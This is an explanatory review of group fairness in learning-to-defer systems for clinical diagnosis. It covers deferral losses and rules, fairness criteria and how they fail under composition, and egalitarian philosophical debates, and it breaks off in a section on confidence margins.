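# Group fairness in learning-to-defer systems for clinical AI

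## How a deferral system divides cases between a model and a clinician

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a person. In medicine, the decision is usually a diagnosis and the person a clinician. A learning-to-defer system has two parts: a model that predicts the diagnosis, and a deferral rule that determines for each patient whether the model or the clinician makes the final decision. Engineers train the two parts together to minimise errors in the final decisions. Classifiers that can pass on hard cases date back to C. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but that work did not address what happens to those cases afterwards. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) examined what happens when a person with their own strengths and blind spots decides them, and named the method learning to defer.

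An error rate is an average over patients, so it can hide differences between groups. A hospital's deferral system could produce fewer wrong diagnoses than its model or its radiologists would alone, yet most of the remaining errors could still fall on one group of patients. Research on group fairness looks for such differences between groups defined by a sensitive attribute, a patient characteristic such as sex, age band or race. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies. Race or ethnicity figured in 56% of them and sex or gender in 52%, but few involved clinicians in making the AI fairer.

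Training a deferral rule requires both the true diagnosis for each image and a clinician's own reading of it. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should Predict?* that collecting both is expensive. In their example, the true label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the reading comes from a single radiologist who took no part in the consensus. Researchers without such data often simulate a clinician by flipping some of the true labels at a chosen rate. Simulated clinicians are useful for studying mechanisms, but they provide weak evidence about real clinicians because the experimenter chooses the bias.

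### One chest X-ray through the system

Suppose a hospital uses a deferral system to look for pneumonia. The model gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of pneumonia. The simplest deferral rule that Madras and colleagues describe has two cut-offs, $t_0$ and $t_1$. The system reports no pneumonia if the score is at or below $t_0$, and pneumonia if it is at or above $t_1$. If the score is in between, the X-ray goes to a radiologist, whose reading becomes the final diagnosis. The radiologist may also have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history. More flexible rules use the image as well as the score, so they can adapt to a radiologist who does well on one kind of image and badly on another.

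Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. System error is the error rate of all final decisions, whether made by the model or the clinician.

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) tested a two-cut-off rule on real physicians' readings in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*. Their model looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. Pooled reviews by at least six physicians served as the ground truth. With cut-offs at 0.357 and 0.643, the model classified 79.2% of the X-rays and a physician classified the other 20.8%. Accuracy was 84.7% for the model alone, 80.8% for the physicians alone and 86.9% for the combination.

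The gain comes from the X-rays that the model passed on, where the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model would have been right 59.6% of the time. These X-rays were a fifth of the cases, so the ten-point difference raised overall accuracy by about two points. This gain over the model alone is small, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The physicians had read every X-ray and the researchers combined the readings afterwards, so nobody in the study worked with a deferral system. Only 14 of the 115 patients were Black, so the data could hardly support a comparison by race.

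### The deferral loss and the ideal rule

Farzaneh and colleagues deferred on the model's uncertainty alone. Learning to defer puts the clinician's errors into the quantity that training minimises. Madras and colleagues write this quantity, the deferral loss, as a sum over patients $i$. With the kept patients first, the deferred ones second and the minus sign folded into $\ell$, it is:

$$L_{\text{defer}} = \sum_{i:\,s_i=0} \ell(y_i, \hat{y}_i) \;+\; \sum_{i:\,s_i=1} \ell(y_i, m_i)$$

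The true diagnosis is $y_i$, the model's prediction is $\hat{y}_i$ and the clinician's is $m_i$. The switch $s_i$ is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model keeps the case. The loss $\ell$ grows as a prediction gets worse; Madras and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the true diagnosis. The formula counts the model's loss on the patients it keeps and the clinician's loss on the patients the system defers. Training can change the model and the switch but not the clinician, whom the formula treats as a fixed black box.

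If $\ell$ is simply 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the average of this sum is the system error. For that version Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule. Take one image $x$. If the model keeps it, the best the model can do is name the most probable diagnosis, and it will be right with probability $\max_y P(y \mid x)$. If the clinician gets it, the chance of a right answer is $P(m = y \mid x)$, where $m$ is the clinician's reading. Nothing ties the choice for one patient to the choice for another, so the system error is lowest when the larger chance wins every time:

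$$\text{defer if} \quad P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{y'} P(y' \mid x)$$

Suppose a model assigns a 0.7 probability of pneumonia to an image. If radiologists read similar images correctly 80% of the time, the system defers to a radiologist. If they are correct only 60% of the time, the model keeps the case, even though its prediction is far from certain.

This ideal, unconstrained rule assumes that the clinician has time for every case, and it ignores groups. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) covers settings where deferral is penalized. For an existing model, the best rule then defers only when the model's expected loss exceeds the clinician's by more than a set threshold. Mozannar and colleagues instead cap the deferral rate.

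Estimating the clinician's chance of being right is difficult in practice because that chance changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues propose a deferral rule that adjusts to the clinician's recent record. It beat standard rules in their tests, which all used simulated experts.

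The system is hard to train directly on its number of errors, because that number changes in whole steps and the usual training methods need a smooth function. Mozannar and Sontag therefore built a smooth substitute. Their network has one output for each diagnosis and an extra output for "defer". In training, every case pushes up the output for the true diagnosis, and a case that the clinician read correctly also pushes up the "defer" output. In use, the system defers when the "defer" output is at least as high as all the others. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best possible network under this substitute follows the ideal rule.

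Because real networks fall short of the best possible one, it matters that the model and the deferral rule are trained together. Mozannar and Sontag show why with a constructed example that has two groups, an expert who is perfect on the larger one, and a model that can only separate cases with a straight boundary. A model trained alone has to use one boundary for both groups and probably fits neither. In joint training, the model fits only the smaller group, and the deferral rule sends the larger group to the expert. An auditor who tested that model by itself would correctly find that it performs very badly on the larger group, but this wouldn't affect those people because the model never decides their cases.

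### Selective classification as a special case

Selective classification leaves the clinician out of the calculation. The model abstains when its confidence is low, and the objective takes no account of who decides the abstained cases. Its usual yardstick, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sets out formally, is the selective risk: the model's average loss on the cases it keeps, at some required level of coverage. A close relative, rejection learning, sets a fixed price $\gamma$ on each abstention in place of a coverage target:

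$$L_{\text{reject}} = \sum_{i:\,s_i=0} \ell(y_i, \hat{y}_i) \;+\; \sum_{i:\,s_i=1} \gamma$$

The abstention loss differs from the deferral loss only in that a constant, $\gamma$, replaces the clinician's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to abstain with a fixed penalty is equivalent to learning to defer to a clinician who is equally good on every case. Suppose the clinician's loss is $\alpha$ on every patient and each deferral adds a penalty $\gamma'$. A deferred patient then contributes $\alpha + \gamma'$ to the loss, so setting $\gamma = \alpha + \gamma'$ makes the two objectives identical.

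*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that when the second decision-maker, here the clinician, is perfect, the ideal rule is Chow's rule, under which the model answers only when its confidence is at least one minus the penalty for abstaining. The ideal rule above also reduces to a confidence threshold when the clinician is imperfect but equally accurate on every case. For example, if the clinician always has a 0.8 chance of being right, the system defers whenever the model's confidence is 0.8 or less.

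Real clinicians are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold sends those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them even when its confidence is low. Similarly, where the doctor is biased against a group of patients and the model less so, Madras and colleagues would have the system defer less often for that group. They also added a fairness penalty to the loss and tested it on simulated decision-makers. A rule based on confidence alone cannot adjust for the doctor's bias, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists uneven abstention between groups among the risks of the approach.

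### Joint decisions and advice

Learning to defer differs from learning to complement, in which the clinician reads every case and the system merges the clinician's prediction with the model's. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, define learning to defer as having either the model or the clinician make the final decision, whereas learning to complement can involve both. Some recent systems, including theirs, choose for each case whether the model, the clinician or both decide.

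The simplest way to merge two readings is to average them. Farzaneh and colleagues also tested a weighted average of model and physician, which reached 87.1% accuracy, 0.2 points above deferral, but required physicians to read every X-ray, about five times as many as under deferral. Other ways of merging trade one kind of error for another. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* paired a model with one emergency physician's real chest X-ray readings. Counting a finding as present when either detected it caught 90.0% of findings, at a specificity of 90.0%. Requiring both to detect it raised specificity to 99.5% but caught only 45.0% of findings. These figures also come from combining independent readings after the fact, so they leave out any effect the model's answer might have had on the physician's judgement.

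In the other arrangement, the model only advises. It marks the scan, but the clinician signs every report and may overrule it, so coverage is zero. Mozannar and Sontag call this the reverse of their own setting, since a person accepts or rejects the model's decision.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have just stopped questioning its flags; the data fit both explanations. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half the flags and others almost none. In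 effect, each radiologist applies their own unwritten deferral rule, which changes over time.

Mozannar and colleagues argue that one reason to prefer deferral is that people rely too heavily on advice when it is wrong, and a system in which only one party decides avoids this problem. Whether or not that holds in a clinic, fairness results for advice systems do not necessarily apply to deferral systems, or vice versa. When a model advises radiologists, a gap between groups depends on which patients they overrule the model for, while under deferral it depends on which patients the rule sends to them.

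### Measuring a gap between groups

Three criteria are common in fairness research, and all three can be computed from a small invented example. The counts below are of final decisions, so they include both patients the model diagnosed and patients a clinician diagnosed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 |
| Positive diagnoses among them | 80 | 40 |
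| Patients without the disease | 400 | 450 |
| Positive diagnoses among them | 40 | 80 |

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive diagnoses in every group, regardless of the true disease rates. Each group has 120 positive diagnoses among 500 patients, or 24%, so the criterion holds.

Equal opportunity requires the system to detect the same proportion of patients who have the disease in every group. It detects 80 of 100 in group A and 40 of 50 in group B, or 80% in both, so it meets this criterion as well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with loans and job offers in mind, where the people to protect are qualified applicants. In diagnosis, patients who have the disease correspond to those applicants.

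Equalized odds, from the same work, is stricter because it requires both the false negative rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups, but the system fails equalized odds because it wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy patients in group A (40 of 400) and nearly 18% in group B (80 of 450).

The example also illustrates Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. Group B has half as much disease as group A and reaches the same 24% rate of positive diagnoses only because so many of its healthy members get false alarms. A flawless system would diagnose 100 patients in group A and 50 in group B, which would violate parity but satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, as a flawless system always does. Most medical studies also seem to prefer comparing performance. Among the group-fairness studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed,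 about 80% compared measures of performance and 31% compared rates of positive predictions, with some doing both. Mozannar and colleagues use a simpler criterion, equal system error. By that standard group B is worse off, with 90 wrong diagnoses to group A's 60.

### The unequal starting point

Imaging models tend to have gaps like these before any deferral. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that learned without diagnostic labels. It wrongly called patients healthy more often if they were women, Black, or aged 18 to 40. On 666 X-rays, the model was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists or better, but its gaps between groups were larger than theirs. Such comparisons with real clinicians are rare, though 666 X-rays is a small sample once split by race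 and sex.

A larger study of models alone suggests where some of the gaps come from. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. No model differed significantly between race groups at either hospital in AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. But false positive rates did differ significantly in many models. At one hospital they differed in 107 of the 117 models, and the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other they differed in 54 models, and the median gap was 6.

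The AUC result is weaker than it sounds, because the test at the first hospital could easily have missed a gap smaller than about 0.08. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models rank patients about equally well within each group but give some groups higher scores overall. A single cut-off then produces more false alarms in the higher-scoring groups.

The deferral rule sends a case to the clinician when its score falls between two cut-offs, $t_0$ and $t_1$. If one group's scores tend to be higher, the rule will probably defer a larger or smaller share of that group's cases than of other patients' cases, even though it does not use group membership.

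## What equal treatment of groups means when decisions are shared

A hospital that wants its deferral system to treat two groups equally has to decide what should be equal. It could equalize the rate of wrong diagnoses, the chance of reaching a clinician, or the model's reliability on the cases it decides alone. One formula connects these aims and shows that meeting one doesn't guarantee the others.

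For a group $g$, let $c_g$ be coverage, $a_g$ the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, and $b_g$ the clinician's error rate on the cases the system defers. The group's system error $E_g$ is then:

$$E_g = c_g \, a_g + (1 - c_g)\, b_g$$

In any deferral system, each patient has exactly one decision-maker. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, apply demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds to the final diagnosis, so a mistake the model would have made on a deferred patient doesn't count.

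Farzaneh and colleagues' results for real physicians show why $b_g$ must cover only the deferred cases. System error across all patients was 13.1%, the sum of 0.792 × 8.6% for the X-rays the model kept and 0.208 × 30.2% for those it deferred. The physicians' error rate over all the X-rays was only 19.2%. Using that figure as $b_g$ would give a system error of 10.8%, which is too low because the deferred X-rays were harder than average. The same mistake could hide a gap between groups if one group's deferred cases were harder than the other's.

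### Equal deferral with unequal error

Suppose a system defers 20% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, and the clinician is wrong on 10% of the deferred cases in each group. The model is wrong on 2% of the cases it keeps in group A and 6% in group B. System error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% in group A and 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8% in group B. Patients in both groups are equally likely to reach a clinician, but those in group B are almost twice as likely to receive a wrong diagnosis.

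The table sets this case beside two others, all with invented numbers. The clinician is wrong on 10% of deferred cases throughout.

| What is equal | Deferral rate (A, B) | Model error on kept cases (A, B) | System error (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 20%, 20% | 2%, 6% | 3.6%, 6.8% |
| Model error on kept cases | 10%, 40% | 2%, 2% | 2.8%, 5.2% |
| System error | 10%, 40% | 4%, 1% | 4.6%, 4.6% |

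Developers can measure the model's error on the cases it keeps without collecting clinicians' readings, so this measure is convenient for finding faults in the model. The deferral rate shows how the system distributes clinicians' time and any waiting that comes with it. Only system error measures a patient's chance of leaving with the wrong diagnosis.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that fairness should be judged by the final diagnosis. They hold that a patient has grounds to complain of unfairness only to the extent that the final decision is unfair, because that decision is what affects the patient's health. A clinician can correct a model's bias or introduce bias when the model has none.

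### Fair parts, unfair whole

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 patients, the model misdiagnoses 20 patients in each group, and so does the clinician, so an audit of either one alone would show no difference in error rates between the groups. In group A, they misdiagnose different patients. An ideal deferral rule sends the clinician the 20 patients the model would get wrong and leaves the other 80 to the model, which eliminates all errors. In group B, they misdiagnose the same 20 patients, so no deferral rule can prevent those errors.

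Errors across both groups fall from 40 to 20. Neither group does worse than it would with the model or the clinician alone, but their error rates now differ by 20 percentage points.

The gap comes entirely from the last term of the formula. Suppose the rule defers the 20 patients in each group whom the model would get wrong. Both groups then have a 20% deferral rate, and the model makes no errors on the cases it keeps. But the clinician is right about every deferred patient in group A and wrong about every one in group B.

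A real deferral rule could not recognise every mistake in advance. If it caught half of the model's mistakes in group A and made no bad deferrals, group A would still have 10 errors and the gap would be 10 points. In this example, improving the deferral rule widens the gap.

Charusaie and Samadi construct a similar example for equal opportunity. Translated into clinical terms, it has four equally common types of patient, all of whom have the disease.

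| Patient type | Group | Model | Clinician | Best deferral system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | detects | misses | detects |
| 2 | A | misses | detects | detects |
| 3 | B | detects | detects | detects |
| 4 | B | misses | misses | misses |

The model and the clinician each detect half the patients in each group, so both satisfy equal opportunity. The best deferral system detects everyone in group A but only half of group B. Charusaie and Samadi add that no deferral system built from this model and this clinician can be both fair and more than 50% accurate. Group B's detection rate is 50% whoever decides, so equal opportunity requires limiting group A to 50% too, which is no better than using the model or the clinician alone. Their method therefore chooses the model and the deferral rule together, under a fairness constraint.

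They attribute the result to Yule's effect, in which two things are uncorrelated in a whole population but correlated within parts of it. Over all four types, the model's success is unrelated to group. If the system defers only type 2, the model detects all of group A and half of group B among the three types it keeps. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, use the same effect to warn that a tool can be fair on average and unfair in the contexts that matter. A deferral rule creates two such contexts by dividing patients between the model and the clinician.

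*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not always form a fair system, and that a designer can sometimes build a fair system from parts that seem unfair.

Both examples of fair parts are invented, so they show that such a gap is possible but not how common it is. To find one in a hospital, an auditor would need the model's and the clinician's readings of the same patients, because their separate error rates don't show how often both are wrong about the same patient in each group.

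### Unfair parts, fair whole

Grote and Keeling give an opposite example, which starts from a real algorithm by Pierson and colleagues that predicts pain from knee X-rays. Clinicians usually grade arthritic knees on a scale that was developed in the 1960s in a white British population, and it accounts for little of the extra pain that Black patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their algorithm on patients' own reports of pain, from a sample that was 20% Black, and it accounted for much more of that extra pain.

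Grote and Keeling then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the clinician and the algorithm are biased in opposite directions. The clinician's accuracy is 0.7 for Black patients and 0.9 for white patients, while the algorithm's is 0.9 for Black patients and 0.7 for white patients. If the two average their scores, Grote and Keeling expect an accuracy of about 0.8 for both groups. This is a rough guess, since the accuracy of an average depends on whether the two err on the same patients. If the algorithm instead diagnoses all the Black patients and the clinician all the white ones, accuracy is still equal but rises to 0.9.

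In the formula, coverage is 100% for Black patients and 0% for white patients, so deferral is as unequal as possible, but system error is 10% for both groups. Grote and Keeling still reject this arrangement. They think that leaving an underserved group to an algorithm while a more privileged group sees a human could be degrading and could damage patients' relationship with their clinicians. It would also give the clinician no reason to examine their own bias.

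Grote and Keeling prefer a version that ignores race. The clinician and the algorithm both read every X-ray and give a confidence score, and the clinician defers if their own confidence is low and the algorithm's is high. Grote and Keeling again expect 0.9 accuracy in both groups, provided that the scores are well calibrated, meaning they match how often each reader is right. The clinician in this example may not meet this condition, because someone who doesn't know that they misjudge Black patients' pain may feel just as sure about those patients, and would then keep cases that should go to the algorithm. Having both read every X-ray also takes more work and doesn't remove the clinician's bias. Grote and Keeling suggest that clinicians should still diagnose some Black patients themselves, under supervision, and learn from a heatmap of the regions the algorithm relied on.

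Their objections are hard to reconcile with the claim that only final decisions can justify a complaint of unfairness. They find dividing patients by race unacceptable even though it gives equally accurate final diagnoses. They can reply that they judge a division of labour by patients' trust and satisfaction as well as by accuracy. But then equal system error is not enough, and it also matters who makes the diagnosis.

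### Is a gap objectionable if no group loses?

In the earlier hospital example, deferral removes every error in group A and none in group B. Is the gap regrettable, or even a reason for the hospital to reject the system?

*Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) compares an outcome in which everyone is at the same level with one in which some people are at that level and others are better off. People who think inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians, disagree about which outcome is better. Strong egalitarians believe that the inequality can make the second outcome worse overall, while moderates believe that the second outcome is worse in one respect but better on balance. A moderate would therefore switch on a deferral system that helped some groups and left the others no worse off, but would still count the resulting gap between groups against it.

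The first argument for equal error rates is that patients in group B have done nothing to deserve a greater risk of misdiagnosis. Inequality can also have bad effects. Parfit mentions conflict and damage to people's self-respect, and in a hospital, patients who learn of the gap may stop coming. An equality target is also practical, because nobody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

This view faces the levelling-down objection. The hospital could close the gap by switching deferral off for group A. Twenty more patients would get a wrong diagnosis and nobody would gain. If inequality is bad in itself, this change must be an improvement in at least one respect, and many people find that absurd. The objection is that nothing about the change is good, so it isn't answered by saying that equality is only one value among several and that the change would be worse on balance. Parfit (2012)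 defends this point by arguing that a moral theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better. In 1997 Parfit thought that the objection had great force but was not decisive.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which says that a change can make things worse in some respect only if it is worse for somebody. He rejects the Slogan, partly because it conflicts with proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. Someone may think it bad that the wicked prosper while the good suffer, even if a more just arrangement would make nobody better off. Temkin accepts what rejecting the Slogan implies about equality, that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which half the people are. He doesn't conclude that anyone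 should blind the sighted, because he thinks equality is not all that matters.

So Parfit's moderates and Temkin would both leave the deferral system on. Their dispute matters more for a system that helps one group and harms the other. Suppose that group A's error falls from 20% to zero while group B's rises from 20% to 25%. If the groups are the same size, overall error still falls from 20% to 12.5%. A moderate egalitarian can consistently accept the system that left group B at 20% and reject this one.

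Parfit's deontic egalitarians offer another way to object to a gap without welcoming levelling down. They think inequality is unjust only if it results from wrongdoing, so they would ask how the gap arose. Patients in group B may have a complaint if the hospital could have collected more data on their group and didn't bother, but there may be no injustice if nobody could have done better for them.

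### How fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning often levels down in practice, narrowing the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can relabel some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with the least certain predictions. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, though part of the gap remains. Many fairness methods would then relabel some white patients from high risk to low risk, so the system would miss more cancers in white patients without helping Black patients.

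Enforcing equal opportunity can lower one group's detection rate because the criterion requires the groups' rates to match but doesn't specify what they should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to change such predictions in both groups, raising one rate and lowering the other.

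Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits on standard datasets about income and credit. Results improved for the worse-off group but worsened for the better-off one. They concede that this doesn't prove the worsening was avoidable. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates by lowering the average rate in every group. All of this evidence comes from models working without a human.

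A deferral system can also level down by sending patients to whichever decision-maker will get them wrong. In Charusaie and Samadi's four-type example, any system that satisfies equal opportunity has to do this to some patients in group A. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it closed because group B improved or because group A got worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues make this complaint about fairness reporting in general. ES-AUC, which combines overall performance and group differences in one score, also doesn't show which group gained or lost. Reporting each group's error before and after the change solves this problem.

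### Raising the group with the most errors

Much of the appeal of equality may come from concern for people who are badly off. Parfit's Priority View expresses that concern by holding that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view the hospital's deferral system is an improvement, since group A gains and group B doesn't lose, but preventing an error in group B now matters more than preventing one in group A.

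A stricter version, maximin, depends only on how the worst-off group fares. Group B's error is 20% with or without deferral, so maximin gives no reason to turn the system on, even though it would prevent 20 misdiagnoses in group A. Temkin notes that critics make a similar complaint about John Rawls's difference principle, which doesn't permit gains for the better-off unless the worse-off gain too. The Priority View avoids this problem but doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse-off should get.

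Priority matters most in practice if clinicians' time is scarce. Suppose, in a modified version of the example, that the clinician could correct all 20 of the model's mistakes in group A and 5 of its 20 in group B, but has time for only 20 patients. If all 20 patients come from group A, the final errors are 0 in group A and 20 in group B. If 15 come from group A and 5 from group B, the final errors are 5 in group A and 15 in group B. Both plans leave 20 errors in total, so minimising system error gives no reason to choose between them. The second plan is better under equality, priority and maximin.

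Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. Every group must reach some floor, such as a detection rate of 90%, and any group may exceed it. The floor protects the worst-off group without giving developers a reason to harm anyone else. But somebody has to choose the floor, and reaching it may require changing predictions the model is more confident about, which reduces accuracy more. A floor can also be impossible to meet. With the present model and clinician, no deferral rule could bring the system error for group B down to 10%. If the hospital required that of every group, it would have to improve the model or the clinician, or else give up the gains for group A.

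All of these arguments treat a group's error rate as a measure of how well off its members are. But Parfit's levels describe how well people's lives go, while an error rate describes only how well one service works for them. If group A has long had worse health care, a gap in its favour may offset that older disadvantage. If group B is the one that has had worse care, the same gap adds to its disadvantage.

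### Differences with a clinical reason

Clinicians also object to equality as a target because groups of patients sometimes differ in ways that matter medically. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, argue that fairness in medicine should aim at equity, meaning care suited to each patient's circumstances, instead of equality between groups. Their clearest example is age, because insisting on the same treatment at every age would ignore prognosis and quality of life. They also point out that men have a higher risk of non-small-cell lung cancer than women, so a difference between the sexes in a model's predictions is not in itself evidence of bias.

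People can defend a biased difference between groups by calling it clinical. An American index of kidney donors predicts a higher risk of transplant failure for kidneys from Black donors, which reduces the number of eligible organs. Critics called this biased, but later research suggested that genetic factors might justify the prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the index should use those factors instead of race. They admit that even for lung cancer, it is hard to tell whether biology explains the whole difference.

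They also warn that forcing a model to perform equally across groups can make it less stable and draw attention away from the cause of a disparity. In Singapore, researchers found worse breast cancer outcomes among Malaysian women than among other women. Further investigation showed that many of them had delayed examinations and treatment for cultural reasons, which adjusting a model would not have changed.

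Most of these examples concern differences in risk or treatment, and they don't apply easily to differences in error rates. A higher rate of lung cancer in men justifies diagnosing it more often in men, but not missing a larger share of the cancers in women. A disease may be harder to see on one group's scans, which would explain a higher error rate and perhaps mean that the developers aren't to blame. But patients in that group would still be misdiagnosed more often, and the hospital would still have a reason to look for a better test.

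### Missed disease and false alarms

System error counts all wrong diagnoses equally, but they affect patients in different ways. In *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) note that a missed disease can delay treatment, while a false alarm can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. They therefore audit the gap between groups separately for each kind of error.

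Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, and a deferral system makes 50 wrong diagnoses in each group. In group A, it misses 40 cases and raises 10 false alarms. In group B, it misses 10 cases and raises 40 false alarms. System error is 5% in both groups, but a patient with the disease is four times as likely to go undetected in group A. If the hospital considers one missed case as bad as ten false alarms, the harm is equivalent to 410 false alarms in group A and 140 in group B. The ten-to-one ratio is a value judgement, though Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that a missed case is much worse than a false alarm in cancer screening.

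The formula for system error also works for missed disease alone, if every term refers only to patients who have the disease:

$$\text{FNR}_g = c_g^{+} a_g^{+} + (1 - c_g^{+})\, b_g^{+}$$

Here $\text{FNR}_g$ is the group's false negative rate, and $c_g^{+}$ is the share of its diseased patients whom the model keeps. Of the diseased patients each decides, the model misses a share $a_g^{+}$ and the clinician misses a share $b_g^{+}$. The share $c_g^{+}$ may differ a lot from the group's overall coverage, so it can differ between groups even when their deferral rates are equal. For example, a system could defer 20% of patients in both groups, but mostly healthy people in one and mostly sick people in the other.

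Separating the errors doesn't remove every conflict. A system that misses 20% of diseased patients and wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy ones in both groups satisfies equalized odds. But if 20% of group A and 10% of group B have the disease, two-thirds of the system's positive diagnoses are correct in group A and only 47% in group B. Grote and Keeling explain that when disease rates differ, an imperfect system can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a positive diagnosis. Alberola and colleagues respond by asking for less than full equality, requiring only that no group face systematic differences in error without clinical support.

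### What deferral itself costs or gives a patient

Deferral can change what a patient goes through even if it leads to the same diagnosis. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses rules that withhold a model's prediction if it is too uncertain and leave a human to decide unaided, using loan applications and the risk of reoffending as cases. Loan applicants with uncertain predictions wait longer, and their results depend more on which loan officer reads the file. If a model is less certain about people from under-represented groups, those people will more often face slower and less consistent decisions.

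Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. An organisation could defend the threshold as a proportionate way to reduce errors. It would have to show that human review does reduce them, and explain why less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model or showing its prediction with a warning, would not work. Their legal argument concerns hypothetical systems outside medicine, in which a human also makes the decisions the model is confident about.

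In a clinic, deferral may be a benefit. Sargeant and colleagues treat diversion to an unaided human as a disadvantage, whereas Grote and Keeling worry about the patients left to the algorithm. If one group is deferred more often, its patients could therefore complain about the wait, while patients in the other group could complain that no doctor ever looked at their scans. Equal deferral rates might satisfy both groups but could leave one with more wrong diagnoses.

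Whether deferral treats a group fairly depends largely on whether it makes the diagnosis more accurate for the patients who have to wait. Most people would probably accept a day's delay for a much smaller chance of a missed cancer. They would have good reason to resent the delay if the clinician were no more accurate on their cases than the model, or if the system had deferred their cases only because its confidence scores were badly calibrated for their group. Sargeant and colleagues consider a legal claim of discrimination stronger in the last situation, because developers could have corrected the scores.

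## How deferring on low confidence affects groups differently

With a confidence threshold, the system sends clinicians the cases in which the model's confidence in its diagnosis is lowest. This works well if confidence tends to be low when the diagnosis is wrong. That may hold for one group of patients but not another, in which case a single threshold will catch most of the errors in the first group but miss many in the second.

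Jones, Sagawa and colleagues worked out when abstaining on low-confidence cases widens accuracy gaps between groups, and tested this on five datasets, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). No clinician, real or simulated, decided the cases the models abstained on, so the results describe only the cases the models kept. As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the kept cases rose in all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst-performing group rose slowly, wavered or fell.

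### Margins and selective accuracy

The analysis uses one number for each case, the margin. Its size is the model's confidence in its prediction, and its sign is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. With two possible diagnoses, Jones and colleagues define confidence as:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model assigns to the diagnosis it predicts. Confidence is 0 when $\hat{p}$ is 0.5 and 1 when $\hat{p}$ is about 0.88. A margin of −1 therefore means the model assigned a probability of about 88% to the wrong diagnosis.

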